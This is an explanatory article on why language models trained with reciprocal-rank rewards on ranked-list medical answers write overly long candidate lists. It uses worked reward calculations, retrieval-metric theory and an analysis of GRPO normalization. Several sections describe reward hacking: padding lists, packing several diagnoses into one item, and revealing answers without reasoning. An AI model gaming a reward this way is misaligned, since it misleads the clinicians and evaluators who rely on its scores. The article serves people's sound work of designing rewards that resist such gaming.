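# Length exploitation of reciprocal-rank rewards: why language models trained on them write long candidate lists, and how to limit it

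## Ranked-list answers and how they are scored

A ranked-list answer gives several candidate answers to one question, the most likely first. Search engines return results this way. Developers more often train language models to give a single answer. Training a model to write lists instead requires a way to score each list, and one natural choice is a score based on the position of the first correct candidate. A model trained on that score may start to write very long lists, because adding candidates to the end never lowers the score.

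A doctor who sees a patient with sudden chest pain and breathlessness rarely settles on one explanation at once. She draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could account for the findings, and works through it. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) argues that medical language models should answer open questions in the same form, partly because a clinician may lean too heavily on a single automated suggestion. It cites a randomized survey study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians who saw a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia became more likely to adopt it, even against their own first impression. A list keeps the alternatives in view, but the paper acknowledges that it does not show how much more likely one candidate is than another. A first candidate with a probability of 50% followed by remote possibilities looks the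 same as a near tie.

(In January 2026 the authors retitled the paper *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* and shifted its emphasis to whether a model stays correct when the requested format changes. The reward formulas below follow the first version.)

### A reward that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a question, each response receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm changes the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. A checkable reward (usually called "verifiable" in the literature) comes from comparing the model's answer with a stored correct answer, often without a second model to judge quality. The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate written examples, which show how long a good list is. A reward only indicates which lists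 scored higher, so if the formula ignores the number of candidates, nothing else in the reward will keep that number down.

Mathematics suits checkable rewards because a program can easily compare two numbers. Diagnoses are written in free text, so the designer needs a rule for deciding when a candidate matches the stored answer. The simplest rule that Taveekitworachai and colleagues used normalizes both texts and counts a candidate as correct if the stored answer appears anywhere inside it. They also tried having another language model judge whether the two phrases mean the same thing. The substring rule takes little compute, but it is loose, because a candidate that reads "pneumonia or pulmonary embolism" matches either diagnosis.

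### Two rewards for the same list

The list length *L* is the number of candidates, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the candidate at position *i* is correct and 0 otherwise.

The **any-position reward** is 1 if a correct candidate stands anywhere in the list, and 0 otherwise:

$$R_{\text{any}} = \max(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_L)$$

Order makes no difference to it. A correct diagnosis in ninth place earns as much as one in first place.

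The **reciprocal-rank reward** depends on where the first correct candidate stands. If *r* is that position, counted from 1, then

$$R_{\text{RR}} = \frac{1}{r}$$

and the reward is 0 if no candidate is correct. The values run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which makes the scale very uneven. Slipping from first place to second costs half a point, while slipping from tenth to eleventh costs less than a hundredth. The average of this reward over a set of questions is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR.

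The following three cases are invented, and each has one stored answer. A traveller becomes breathless after a long flight, and the stored answer is pulmonary embolism. A student has pain low on the right side of the abdomen, and the stored answer is appendicitis. A 75-year-old woman has a new headache, and her jaw aches when she chews. The stored answer is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries.

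| Case | The model's list | Any-position reward | Reciprocal-rank reward | Correct / listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | pulmonary embolism; pneumonia | 1 | 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Student | gastroenteritis; ectopic pregnancy; appendicitis; kidney stone | 1 | 1/3 | 1 / 4 |
| Woman of 75 | migraine; tension headache | 0 | 0 | 0 / 2 |

Coverage is the share of questions for which the list contains a correct answer. Here it is 2 out of 3, or 67%, which by definition is also the average any-position reward. The MRR is (1 + 1/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.44. Precision is the share of listed candidates that are correct. The three lists hold eight candidates, two of them correct, so precision is 25%.

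Adding six wrong diagnoses to the end of the student's list brings it to ten but changes neither of its rewards, since appendicitis is still third. Adding cluster headache, sinusitis and, in fifth place, giant cell arteritis to the older woman's list raises its any-position reward from 0 to 1 and its reciprocal-rank reward from 0 to 0.2. With both changes, coverage over the three cases is 100% and the MRR is about 0.51, while precision has dropped to 3 correct candidates out of 17, or 18%. The six diagnoses added to the student's list affect only precision, which neither reward includes.

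The example also shows that, under both formulas, adding a candidate to the end of a list never lowers the reward. The addition raises the reward if it is the first correct candidate in the list and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Under the reciprocal-rank reward, however, a wrong guess placed above the correct answer lowers the reward by pushing that answer down.

Low precision means that most of a list's candidates don't match the stored answer, but it does not necessarily mean that they are wrong. When the benchmark stores a single correct answer and the list has no duplicates, precision cannot exceed 1/*L*, so a sensible differential of five conditions can score at most 20%. Unmatched candidates can also be valid answers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues took lists that one of their models had written for 1,149 questions and rescored them against several expert-approved answers per question.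 They found that 43 lists previously counted as wrong contained a valid answer.

### The five-answer limit at TREC-8

Researchers first used reciprocal rank in question answering to compare systems in a public evaluation. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, added a question-answering track at its eighth meeting, TREC-8, in 1999. *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Report* (Voorhees, 2000) describes the track as the first large-scale evaluation of question-answering systems not confined to one subject. The organizers posed 200 short factual questions. For each question, according to TREC's *Question Answering Track*, a system could return a ranked list of up to five responses, each with its source document, and the score was the reciprocal rank of the correct response.

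The rules also limited each response to either 50 or 250 bytes (a byte is roughly one letter in English), so five responses came to at most 250 or 1,250 bytes per question. Voorhees reports that fairly simple "bag-of-words" methods, which consider the words in a text but not their order, were good enough when a response could be as long as a paragraph. The 50-byte task called for more sophisticated processing. With the longer limit, a system could return the text around an answer without working out which words were the answer.

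With five places, the score can take only six values: 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 0. TREC's *Reciprocal Rank*, a slide that accompanied the track, lists this property and two others. A system gets no credit for finding more than one correct answer, because only the first counts, and none for recognizing that it cannot answer. An empty list and five wrong answers both score 0, so even in 1999 systems had no reason to leave a place empty. Two years later, according to TREC's *Question Answering Collections*, the track let systems return "NIL" to indicate that the document collection held no correct answer.

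So the score has rewarded guessing since it was first used in this field. At TREC-8, the rule about list length kept this incentive harmless, but that rule was not part of the formula. At worst, a system could give a reader five short wrong answers. Alongside the MRR, the organizers also published the number of questions for which a system found no correct response. This number is the complement of coverage, and it let readers distinguish a system that found most answers but ranked them poorly from one that ranked well but missed many.

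A designer who uses 1/*r* as a training reward can easily omit TREC-8's limit on list length. Taveekitworachai and colleagues modelled their reward on MRR and set no largest *r*, and they warn in the same passage that models may exploit it with excessively long lists. Without a limit, a correct answer in fiftieth place still earns 0.02, but it would have earned nothing in TREC-8 because lists could not be that long. TREC also scored finished systems, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score to update the model throughout training, so a small advantage for longer lists can accumulate. Restoring a maximum number of candidates is one of several possible remedies.

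### List length is not reasoning length

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in research on these models, "length" often means the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in that reasoning. For example, *Shorten After You're Right*, by Yuan, Xie and colleagues, proposes a penalty on long reasoning because it takes up memory and time. The penalty applies only to responses that are already correct, since a cruder one can destabilize training and suppress exploration. Because a token penalty does not depend on the number of candidates, a model could satisfy it by reasoning less and still keep every diagnosis on its list.

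Output length and list length can move in opposite directions. Taveekitworachai and colleagues gave the same models a plain prompt and a prompt that asked for written reasoning first. Nearly all the models produced longer output when asked to reason, yet many listed fewer candidates. The average list from Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, shrank from 3.05 candidates to 2.36, while that from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini grew slightly, from 3.26 to 3.72. The average for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rose from 2.39 to 185.72, with lists full of repeated items, although the model had not yet been trained on any list reward. These averages leave out empty lists and lists that the scoring program could not read, so a prompt that causes many formatting errors can shift the average by changing which lists are counted. This could account for the small changes. The jump to 185.72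 is too large to explain this way, though a minority of extremely long lists may account for much of it.

Total response length is a poor substitute for either measure. Suppose a response contains 1,000 tokens of reasoning and each diagnosis takes five tokens (invented figures). If the list grows from three diagnoses to ten, the response grows by only about 3%, which would be hard to notice on a chart of response length during training. Measuring list growth requires counting candidates, preferably distinct ones, since a list of 185 items may contain only a dozen different candidates.

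### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way the reward's designer did not want. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable whatever the reason for their score, so a model can do this without intending to.

Models trained for medical question answering can also exploit rewards without producing a ranked list. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a model that is instructed to give its reasoning and then its answer in a fixed format, but may collect the reward by revealing the answer early without proper reasoning. Taveekitworachai and colleagues found behavior closer to list growth when they trained a model to give one short answer under the substring rule. The model often put several answers in the space meant for one, which raised its reward because any of them could contain the stored answer. The language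 models that judged the finished system were instructed to penalize such responses, and it scored poorly on their measures. The behavior carried over to ranked lists, where single items often held several answers.

A cap on the number of candidates does little if one candidate can hold five diagnoses. The byte limit at TREC-8 largely prevented this. "Pulmonary embolism" takes 18 bytes, so a 50-byte answer could have held two diagnoses of that length but not three.

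Whether a long list counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted. If a hospital uses the model to check for overlooked conditions, twenty plausible candidates per patient may be acceptable. The same list is a failure in an emergency department where a doctor has time to consider only four. The reciprocal-rank formula gives the list the same reward in both cases.

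## Calculating what one more candidate earns

Before training, a designer can calculate how much each extra candidate adds to the average reward by writing a formula for the average reward at a given list length and comparing its values for lists that differ by one candidate. *Less is More* (Chen and Karger, 2006) takes a similar approach to search engines, recommending that they rank documents to maximize the expected value of whatever measure will score the results. To the objection that this is teaching to the test, the paper replies that gaming happens when the test fails to measure what people want from the system. By that standard, a list reward is sound if the list that maximizes it is one that somebody would want to read.

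The derivations and worked examples below come from no published source unless the text names one.

### The expected reward of a list

Suppose a question has exactly one right answer and the model lists no candidate twice. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the candidate at position *k* is the right answer. At most one candidate can be right, so the first correct candidate stands at position *k* with probability *p*ₖ, and the list then earns 1/*k*. The expected reciprocal rank of a list of length *L* is therefore

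$$E[R_{\text{RR}}] = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \frac{p_k}{k}$$

Appending a candidate leaves these terms alone and adds one more, so the gain from the next candidate is

$$\Delta_{\text{RR}} = \frac{p_{L+1}}{L+1}$$

This gain is never negative, because probabilities can't be. Under the any-position reward, the expected reward is the sum of the probabilities, so the next candidate adds *p*ₗ₊₁, which is *L* + 1 times as much as it adds under the reciprocal-rank reward.

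A designer rarely knows these probabilities for a single question but can easily estimate their averages. The untrained model writes lists of, say, twenty candidates for a few hundred questions, and a program records the position of the first correct candidate in each list. If *f*ₖ is the share of questions whose first correct candidate is at position *k*, then the MRR of the lists cut to *L* candidates is exactly the sum of *f*ₖ/*k* for *k* from 1 to *L*. This holds even when questions have several valid answers. If 10 of 500 questions have their first correct candidate in sixth place, *f*₆ is 0.02, and allowing a sixth candidate raises the MRR by 0.02/6, or about 0.003. Training can change both the candidates and their order, so the count is worth repeating at later checkpoints.

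### Why the likeliest candidate comes first

Take two neighbours in the list, one at position *k* with probability *a* and the next with probability *b*. Together they contribute *a*/*k* + *b*/(*k* + 1) to the expected reciprocal rank. If they change places, they contribute *b*/*k* + *a*/(*k* + 1). The first arrangement is better by

$$\frac{a-b}{k(k+1)}$$

which is positive whenever *a* is larger than *b*. Any list with a less likely candidate directly above a more likely one can therefore gain from a swap, and repeated swaps lead to a list in falling order of probability.

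The divisor *k*(*k* + 1) also makes order matter less further down the list. If the first two candidates have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.15, swapping them lowers the expected reward by 0.25/2, or 0.125. If the fourth and fifth have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.03, swapping them lowers it by 0.02/20, or 0.001. The reward therefore gives a model a strong incentive to choose the right first candidate and almost none to order the later ones correctly.

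The best list of six candidates is therefore the best list of five with one more at the end. A model that adds a candidate there loses none of the expected reward from the earlier ones. Suppose the list holds three candidates with probabilities 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10, for an expected reciprocal rank of 0.508, and the model has a fourth with probability 0.05. Adding the fourth candidate at the end raises the expectation to 0.521, while putting it first would lower the expectation to 0.325.

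Ordering candidates from most to least probable is best only because exactly one answer is right. When several candidates can be right together, Chen and Karger showed that ranking by individual probability can do worse than a more varied list. Their example is a search for "Trojan horse", which may refer to malware or to the Trojan War. A system that ranks each page by its own probability may fill the list with pages on the likelier meaning, and if the user meant the other one, every page is useless.

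The same thing can happen with diagnoses if a language model acts as judge and accepts synonyms. Suppose it accepts "pulmonary embolism" with probability 0.50. It accepts "blood clot in the lung" with probability 0.45, and only when it also accepts the first wording. It accepts "pneumonia" with probability 0.30, and only when it rejects both other answers. Listing them from most to least probable earns 0.50 + 0 + 0.30/3 = 0.60, and moving pneumonia to second place raises this to 0.65. Chen and Karger found exact optimization intractable, so they approximated it by filling each position on the assumption that everything above it is wrong. This kind of correlation changes the best order, but appending a candidate still cannot lower the reward. In general, the appended candidate's gain is the probability that it is right and everything above it is wrong, divided by its position.

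### Five candidates under two rewards

Suppose a model's five best candidates for one patient have probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The remaining 0.27 belongs to diagnoses the model has not listed.

| List length | Probability of the last candidate | Coverage (expected any-position reward) | Expected reciprocal rank | Gain in reciprocal rank from the last candidate | Expected precision |
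|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.521 | 0.013 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.527 | 0.006 | 0.146 |

Lengthening the list from one candidate to five adds 0.33 to the any-position reward and 0.127 to the reciprocal-rank reward. The difference is larger beyond the fifth place. Because the candidates are listed in falling order of probability, no later candidate can have a probability above 0.03, so the model needs at least nine more to cover the remaining 0.27. Nine candidates with a probability of 0.03 each, in places six to fourteen, would add 0.27 to the any-position reward but only 0.029 to the reciprocal-rank reward. The rank discount therefore considerably weakens the incentive to write longer lists.

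The gain from a longer list also depends on the question. If the model assigns probability 0.90 to its first candidate and 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 to the next four, listing all five instead of one raises the expected reciprocal rank from 0.90 to 0.937, about 4%. If it has ten candidates at 0.10 each, listing all ten instead of one raises it from 0.10 to 0.29. Extra candidates therefore add the most reward on questions where the model is least certain, so a training set full of hard questions strengthens the incentive to write long lists.

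In neither case does the gain become negative, because the formula contains no cost. The textbook theory of ranking treats cost as a separate ingredient. Stanford University's *Introduction to Information Retrieval*, a set of lecture slides, first derives the rule of ranking by probability for a simple case without selection costs, and then turns to a more complex case with retrieval costs. To see what a cost would do, let *C* be the loss from leaving out the right answer and *C*′ the loss from listing a wrong one. Listing a candidate of probability *p* is then worthwhile when

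$$p\,C > (1-p)\,C'$$

Both list rewards set *C*′ to zero, so any candidate with a chance of being correct is worth listing. The rank discount shrinks the left side of the inequality as the list grows, but the inequality still holds at every position because the right side is zero.

The size of the gain does not reliably predict how long a trained model's lists will be. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained the same starting model on each reward, and the reciprocal-rank version averaged 16.97 candidates per list against 5.94 for the any-position version, although the calculation would suggest the opposite order. One run per reward is thin evidence, but it is a reason not to dismiss a gain of 0.006 as too small to matter, particularly since the training algorithm standardizes rewards within each group of responses.

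### Additions that earn a little and additions that earn nothing

The formula covers two kinds of addition, which call for different explanations when they turn up in a trained model.

A new, plausible candidate has a positive probability of being correct, so adding it raises the expected reward, which the model is trained to maximize. In any one scored response, the candidate earns either nothing or 1/(*L* + 1), and the outcome is unknown when the model writes the list.

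Repeating a candidate, or adding any candidate after the first correct one, does not change the reward, so the model has no incentive to write these additions or to leave them out.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues report that the longest lists in their medical study came from four of the other models they trained on list rewards, which averaged over 700 items per list. A candidate at position 700 can add at most 1/700, or 0.0014, and only if it is certain to be the answer. If the candidates are distinct and in descending order of probability, the 700th cannot have a probability above 1/700 (otherwise the first 700 would sum to more than 1), so its expected gain is at most 1/490,000. A gain that small is unlikely to explain why a model writes 700 items. The researchers suggest that the models repeat themselves at the end of the list and have become less likely to produce the token that ends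 the response. If so, the repeated items earned no reward but also no penalty, so the reward did nothing to correct them.

The list of about 17 candidates looks like the kind that the reward encourages. Taveekitworachai and colleagues describe that model's lists as long but diverse, whereas some of their models trained on written examples produced repetitive lists. Counting distinct candidates is therefore a first step in diagnosing why a list is long. Distinct, plausible conditions late in the list suggest that the model is adding candidates for small gains in reward, while repeats suggest that it is failing to stop.

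The matching rule determines which candidates count as distinct. Under the substring rule, "heart attack" does not match a stored answer of "myocardial infarction". When a model can't predict which wording the benchmark uses, listing both raises its expected reward, because the scoring program treats them as two candidates, each with its own probability of a match, even though they name the same diagnosis. A judge that recognizes synonyms removes this gain, and the second wording becomes a repeat that doesn't change the reward.

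### Appending one wrong item

A designer can test any rule for scoring lists in a few minutes by scoring a list, appending one candidate that is certainly wrong, and scoring it again. If the score does not fall, the rule does nothing to limit the list's length.

This example adds a fifth candidate, migraine, to the student's earlier list, which had the correct diagnosis third of four. Four of the scores used here have not yet been introduced. Recall is the share of all correct answers that the list contains. Average precision is the mean, over all correct answers, of the precision of the list down to that answer, with zero for any answer the list misses. Discounted cumulative gain is the sum of 1/log₂(*k* + 1) over the correct candidates, where *k* is a candidate's position. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

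| Score | Four candidates | With a wrong fifth | Does it fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-position reward | 1 | 1 | No |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.33 | 0.33 | No |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | No |
| Average precision | 0.33 | 0.33 | No |
| Discounted cumulative gain | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Precision | 0.25 | 0.20 | Yes |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Yes |

When a question has one stored answer, recall equals the any-position reward, and average precision equals the reciprocal rank, 1/*r*. Most medical benchmarks store one answer per question, so replacing reciprocal rank with average precision would change nothing for them. Discounted cumulative gain would strengthen the incentive to write long lists. It discounts later positions less, so a correct candidate in tenth place earns 0.29 instead of 0.10.

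Precision in the table is calculated over the whole list. Search evaluation commonly uses precision at *k*, which divides the number of correct candidates among the first *k* by *k*, regardless of the list's length. Precision at 5 would be 0.20 for both of the student's lists, because the divisor is five even for the list of four. Adding more wrong candidates to the end of either list would not change it.

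Precision and F1 do not fall if the list contains no correct candidate, because both are already zero and stay there however many wrong candidates the model adds. Even these scores therefore give the model no reason to stop on a question it cannot answer. On questions it can answer, they may favor lists that are too short. In the five-candidate example, expected precision and expected F1 are both highest for a list of one, and expected F1 drops from 0.40 to 0.37 when the model adds a second candidate. A designer who wants a differential diagnosis would need a score that rewards stopping at a longer list.

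### A formal requirement from information retrieval

Researchers in information retrieval had turned this test into a formal requirement before anyone trained a medical model on ranked lists. Amigó, Spina and Carrillo-de-Albornoz (2018), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics*, set out ten constraints that a good measure of search results should satisfy. They call the fifth "confidence". If *Q* is the score, **d** a list of documents and *d*⁻ a document that is not relevant, it requires

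$$Q(\mathbf{d}) > Q(\mathbf{d}, d^{-})$$

for every list. Their reason is that the point at which a system stops returning results matters to the person who reads them, so noise at the bottom should lower the score. They compared twenty measures, including one of their own, and only two satisfied this constraint. Reciprocal rank, average precision and discounted cumulative gain all failed. So did precision at a fixed *k*, as the student's list would lead one to expect.

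Moffat (2013), in *Seven Numeric Properties of Effectiveness Metrics*, considers nearly the opposite property. He calls a measure monotonic if extending the ranking by one place never lowers its score, and he counts this as desirable when a reported result should be a lower bound on performance. Seven of his thirteen measures are monotonic, including reciprocal rank, recall, average precision and the any-position score, which he calls HIT. Precision is not monotonic, because adding an irrelevant document after five relevant ones lowers it from 1.0 to 0.83.

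The two requirements formally conflict, but they serve different needs. In Moffat's setting, the experimenter chooses the depth of evaluation, and the ranking grows when assessors judge more of the documents the system has already returned. A score that fell whenever they read further would be awkward to report. In the setting of Amigó and colleagues, the system controls how much it returns. A language model that writes its own list also controls its length, so the confidence constraint is the relevant one for a training reward. A reward designer could easily miss this, because monotonicity is a virtue in the literature that reciprocal rank comes from.

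The two measures that pass do so by subtracting a cost for every item. One is an existing measure called Expected Utility. The other is Rank-Biased Utility, which Amigó and colleagues introduced. It assumes a reader who works down the list and goes on to the next item with a fixed probability, here written *q*. Each item costs the reader an effort *e*. For a question with one topic and a first correct candidate at position *r* that fully satisfies the reader, the formula simplifies to

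$$\text{RBU} = q^{r} - e\,(q + q^2 + \dots + q^L)$$

With *q* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, both among the values that Amigó and colleagues tried, the student's list of four scores 0.42, and appending migraine lowers the score to 0.36. A candidate at position *k* adds *q*ᵏ(*p*ₖ − *e*) to the expected score, so it is worth listing at any position when its probability exceeds *e*. In the paper's own example, an item with a relevance of 0.1 and an effort of 0.1 likewise brings no net gain.

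The constraint requires the score to fall but not by any particular amount, and the amount matters for training. In Rank-Biased Utility, the penalty for an added item shrinks with depth as fast as the gain does. With the same two values, the penalties for all items beyond the sixtieth total less than 0.002, so a list of 700 scores almost the same as a list of 60. Precision has a similar weakness, since adding a wrong candidate to a list of 700 with one correct candidate lowers it by about two millionths. Either score would discourage a model from writing an eighth candidate much more than an eight-hundredth. A designer worried about runaway lists should therefore run the appended-item test at several lengths and measure how far the score falls each time.

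The case for the confidence constraint rests mainly on the argument about the reader's time, because the experiments of Amigó and colleagues offer it only limited support. They measured how well each score reflects improvements that the other scores agree on, using 30 sets of results submitted to TREC's 2014 Web Track. Rank-Biased Utility came first with 0.802, several other measures reached 0.796, and reciprocal rank reached 0.649. But Rank-Biased Utility scored the same at every effort cost from 0.001 to 0.5. Its lead grew to 0.21 in simulations that cut the lists to random lengths of up to 50. However, the simulations also changed the relevance grades and topic weights, and Expected Utility, which also satisfies the constraint, did no better in them than measures without an effort cost.

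### Where the calculation applies

This assumes that the model can always write another candidate, which many ranking tasks do not allow. In reranking, for example, the model reorders a fixed set of documents, so it cannot add any more once it has listed them all.

*MM-R5* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to order page images by their relevance to a question. Its main reward adds 1/*j*³ for each relevant page at position *j* and divides the total by the highest attainable total. This reward fails the appended-item test just as 1/*r* does, since adding an irrelevant page at the end doesn't lower it. The task limits the damage because the scoring program merges duplicates and there are only as many valid page numbers as pages. A separate format reward also falls when the list is longer or shorter than the set of pages. If the set holds ten pages and the model returns all ten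 plus two invented page numbers, the length term is 0.8 and the share of valid numbers is 10/12, so the format reward, which is their product, falls from 1 to 0.67. *Ranking-aware Reinforcement Learning for Ordinal Ranking* (2026) also includes a reward for matching the length of the reference sequence.

Recommendation lists fall between reranking and free diagnosis. In *Rank-GRPO* (2025), a model that recommends items in conversation writes the list itself, but the instructions ask for a set number, *N*. The reward is based on discounted cumulative gain over the first *N* places, so without a further rule, item *N* + 1 would neither raise nor lower it. The method therefore adds a penalty for each item beyond *N*, to discourage over-generation "despite explicit instructions". A cutoff in the score is weaker than the rule at TREC-8, which limited the list itself, because the cutoff removes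 the small gain from a plausible extra candidate but does not penalize repeats and other worthless items.

A medical model that answers in free text supplies its own candidates, with no fixed set to reorder and no reference length to match. It can usually add another condition, or another wording of one it has already listed.

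## What the training algorithm does with the reward

Even a gain of 0.006 from a fifth candidate can change how a model writes, because the training algorithm can amplify it. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question and rescales the differences between their rewards. A list with a reward of 0.02 can therefore influence training as much as one with a reward of 1.

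### One GRPO step

verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a page in the manual of the open-source library that the medical study used, presents GRPO as a way to avoid training a second model to estimate how good a response is. The average reward of a group of responses serves as the standard of comparison instead. One step runs as follows:

1. The model writes *G* responses to a question.
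2. A program gives each response a reward, *R*ᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each *R*ᵢ.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The quotient is the response's advantage, *A*ᵢ.
5. It adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those of responses with a negative advantage become less probable.

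Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if the fifth candidate is correct, the four wrong candidates above it and anything below it get the same advantage as the correct one.

In the medical study, *G* was eight. Each batch held 256 questions, so the model wrote 2,048 responses per batch. Training went through 14,382 open-ended questions twice, which took about 112 batches, and the model wrote only two groups of eight responses to each question.

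### A hard question

The groups below and their rewards are invented examples. Suppose the right diagnosis is rare and not among the model's first guesses. Six of the eight responses list two candidates each and miss it. The other two list ten candidates each, with the right diagnosis fifth in one and eighth in the other.

| Responses | List length | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage (population) | Advantage (sample) |
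|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 0.200 | 0.159 | 2.19 | 2.05 |
| One | 10 | 0.125 | 0.084 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Six | 2 | 0 | −0.041 | −0.56 | −0.52 |

The last two columns differ because the population standard deviation divides the sum of squared differences from the mean by eight, the number of responses, while the sample standard deviation divides it by seven. The verl source code uses the sample version.

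The update makes both long lists more probable and all six short ones less probable. The calculation does not take length into account, but in this group only the long lists succeeded. The token that ended the short lists after the second candidate becomes less probable, and the tokens that began the third and later candidates in the long lists become more probable.

The candidates below the correct one also become more probable, although they added nothing to the reward. Over many samples these pushes should cancel, because other lists with the answer in the same place will stop there and receive the same advantage. Liu and colleagues prove in their appendix that if a quantity does not depend on the choice of a token, multiplying that token's update by it adds nothing on average. But two groups of eight samples are too few for the pushes to cancel reliably, so a model can pick up useless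 habits from the few lists that happened to succeed.

### A lone hit

The rescaling has its most surprising effect when only one list in the group contains the answer. Let that list earn *x* and the other *G* − 1 lists earn nothing. The mean is *x*/*G*, so the successful list stands *x*(*G* − 1)/*G* above it. The population standard deviation works out at *x*√(*G* − 1)/*G*. Dividing one by the other gives

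$$A = \sqrt{G-1}$$

The reward *x* cancels out, so with eight responses the advantage is √7, or about 2.65, wherever the correct candidate appears in the list. Using the sample standard deviation instead gives an advantage of (*G* − 1)/√*G*, or about 2.47.

| Position of the only correct candidate in the group | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 2.47 |
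| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0875 | 2.47 |
| 700 | 0.0014 | 0.00125 | 2.47 |

verl adds a millionth to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but even at position 700 this changes the advantage by only about 0.2%.

For a lone hit, GRPO turns the reciprocal-rank reward into the any-position reward. An extra candidate still has to be correct to count, but its position no longer reduces its influence, so the *p*/(*L* + 1) in the earlier calculation effectively becomes *p*. At most, this makes the two rewards equal, so it cannot explain why the model trained on reciprocal rank wrote longer lists than the model trained on the any-position reward.

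The result fails when the group contains several hits, because a hit gets a positive advantage only if its reciprocal rank exceeds the group's mean reward. Suppose one list has the answer first, another has it tenth, and the other six don't contain it. The mean reward is 0.1375, but the list with the answer in tenth place gets only 0.1, so its advantage is −0.11 and it becomes less probable. On questions where the model often puts the correct answer first, the discount therefore works as intended and discourages lists that reach the answer late.

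It also fails when the algorithm skips the division by the standard deviation, which verl allows. The advantage of a lone hit at position *r* is then 0.875/*r*, so the full discount for later positions applies again. Liu and colleagues recommend leaving out the division because it gives extra weight to questions whose rewards barely vary, which under a right-or-wrong reward are the very easy and very hard ones. Under a reciprocal-rank reward, a group's rewards also barely vary when its only hit comes late, so the division magnifies a lone hit in tenth place ten times as much as one in first place.

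A second reward component can bring the discount back too. When the prompt asked for written reasoning, Taveekitworachai and colleagues added a format reward of equal weight for marking off the reasoning correctly. If all eight responses earn it, it cancels out. If one of the seven misses fails to earn it, that failure dominates the standard deviation, and a lone hit gets an advantage of 1.87 in first place but only 0.59 in tenth. The result for a lone hit without a format failure probably matters more once a model has learned the format.

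### An easy question

Suppose all eight lists start with the right answer but range in length from one candidate to forty. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero. The question contributes nothing to the update, so it does not make the forty-item list less probable. The same holds when none of the eight lists contains the right answer.

Training discourages a long list only when another list in its group scores higher, for example because the long list's extra guesses pushed the correct answer down. Training on hard questions can therefore lengthen lists, while training on easy questions leaves their length unchanged. Since the same weights produce the answers to both, the habit of writing long lists may spread to questions where the first candidate was enough. This spread is an inference that the medical study did not test separately.

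Some versions of GRPO include a KL term, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which applies even when all the responses in a group get equal rewards. The medical study left it out, as is now common. Liu and colleagues argue that a KL term matters when the reward comes from a learned model, which may be inaccurate on unfamiliar responses, and that a fixed rule removes this concern. Their argument is reasonable for mathematics, but it assumes that the rule measures what the designer wants, and a list reward with no penalty for length may not. A KL term would not reliably limit list length anyway, because it pulls the model towards its behaviour before training, when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 already wrote very long lists on average if asked to reason first.

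### Length bias in the loss

GRPO can also favor long responses through a separate route that has nothing to do with how the reward treats lists. After computing the advantages, the algorithm must combine the tokens of all the responses into a single quantity to optimize. Leaving out the clipping rule that limits each update, the original formula is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i$$

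where |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in response *i* and *ρ* is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Each token therefore has a weight of *A*ᵢ/|*o*ᵢ|. A wrong response of 100 tokens with an advantage of −0.52 gives each token −0.0052, while one of 1,000 tokens gives each token a tenth of that. Long wrong responses get off lightly. For correct responses the effect runs the other way, because a short one gets the larger push per token.

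For ranked lists, the effect is tiny unless the list is very long. In the earlier example, listing ten diagnoses instead of three lengthened the response by only about 3%. Listing 600 would reduce the penalty on each token of a miss by about three quarters.

Liu and colleagues tested the bias by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward. They compared GRPO with their variant, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by response length and by the standard deviation. Responses grew longer under both at first, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. On the test questions, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers than GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions, the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from dividing by length.

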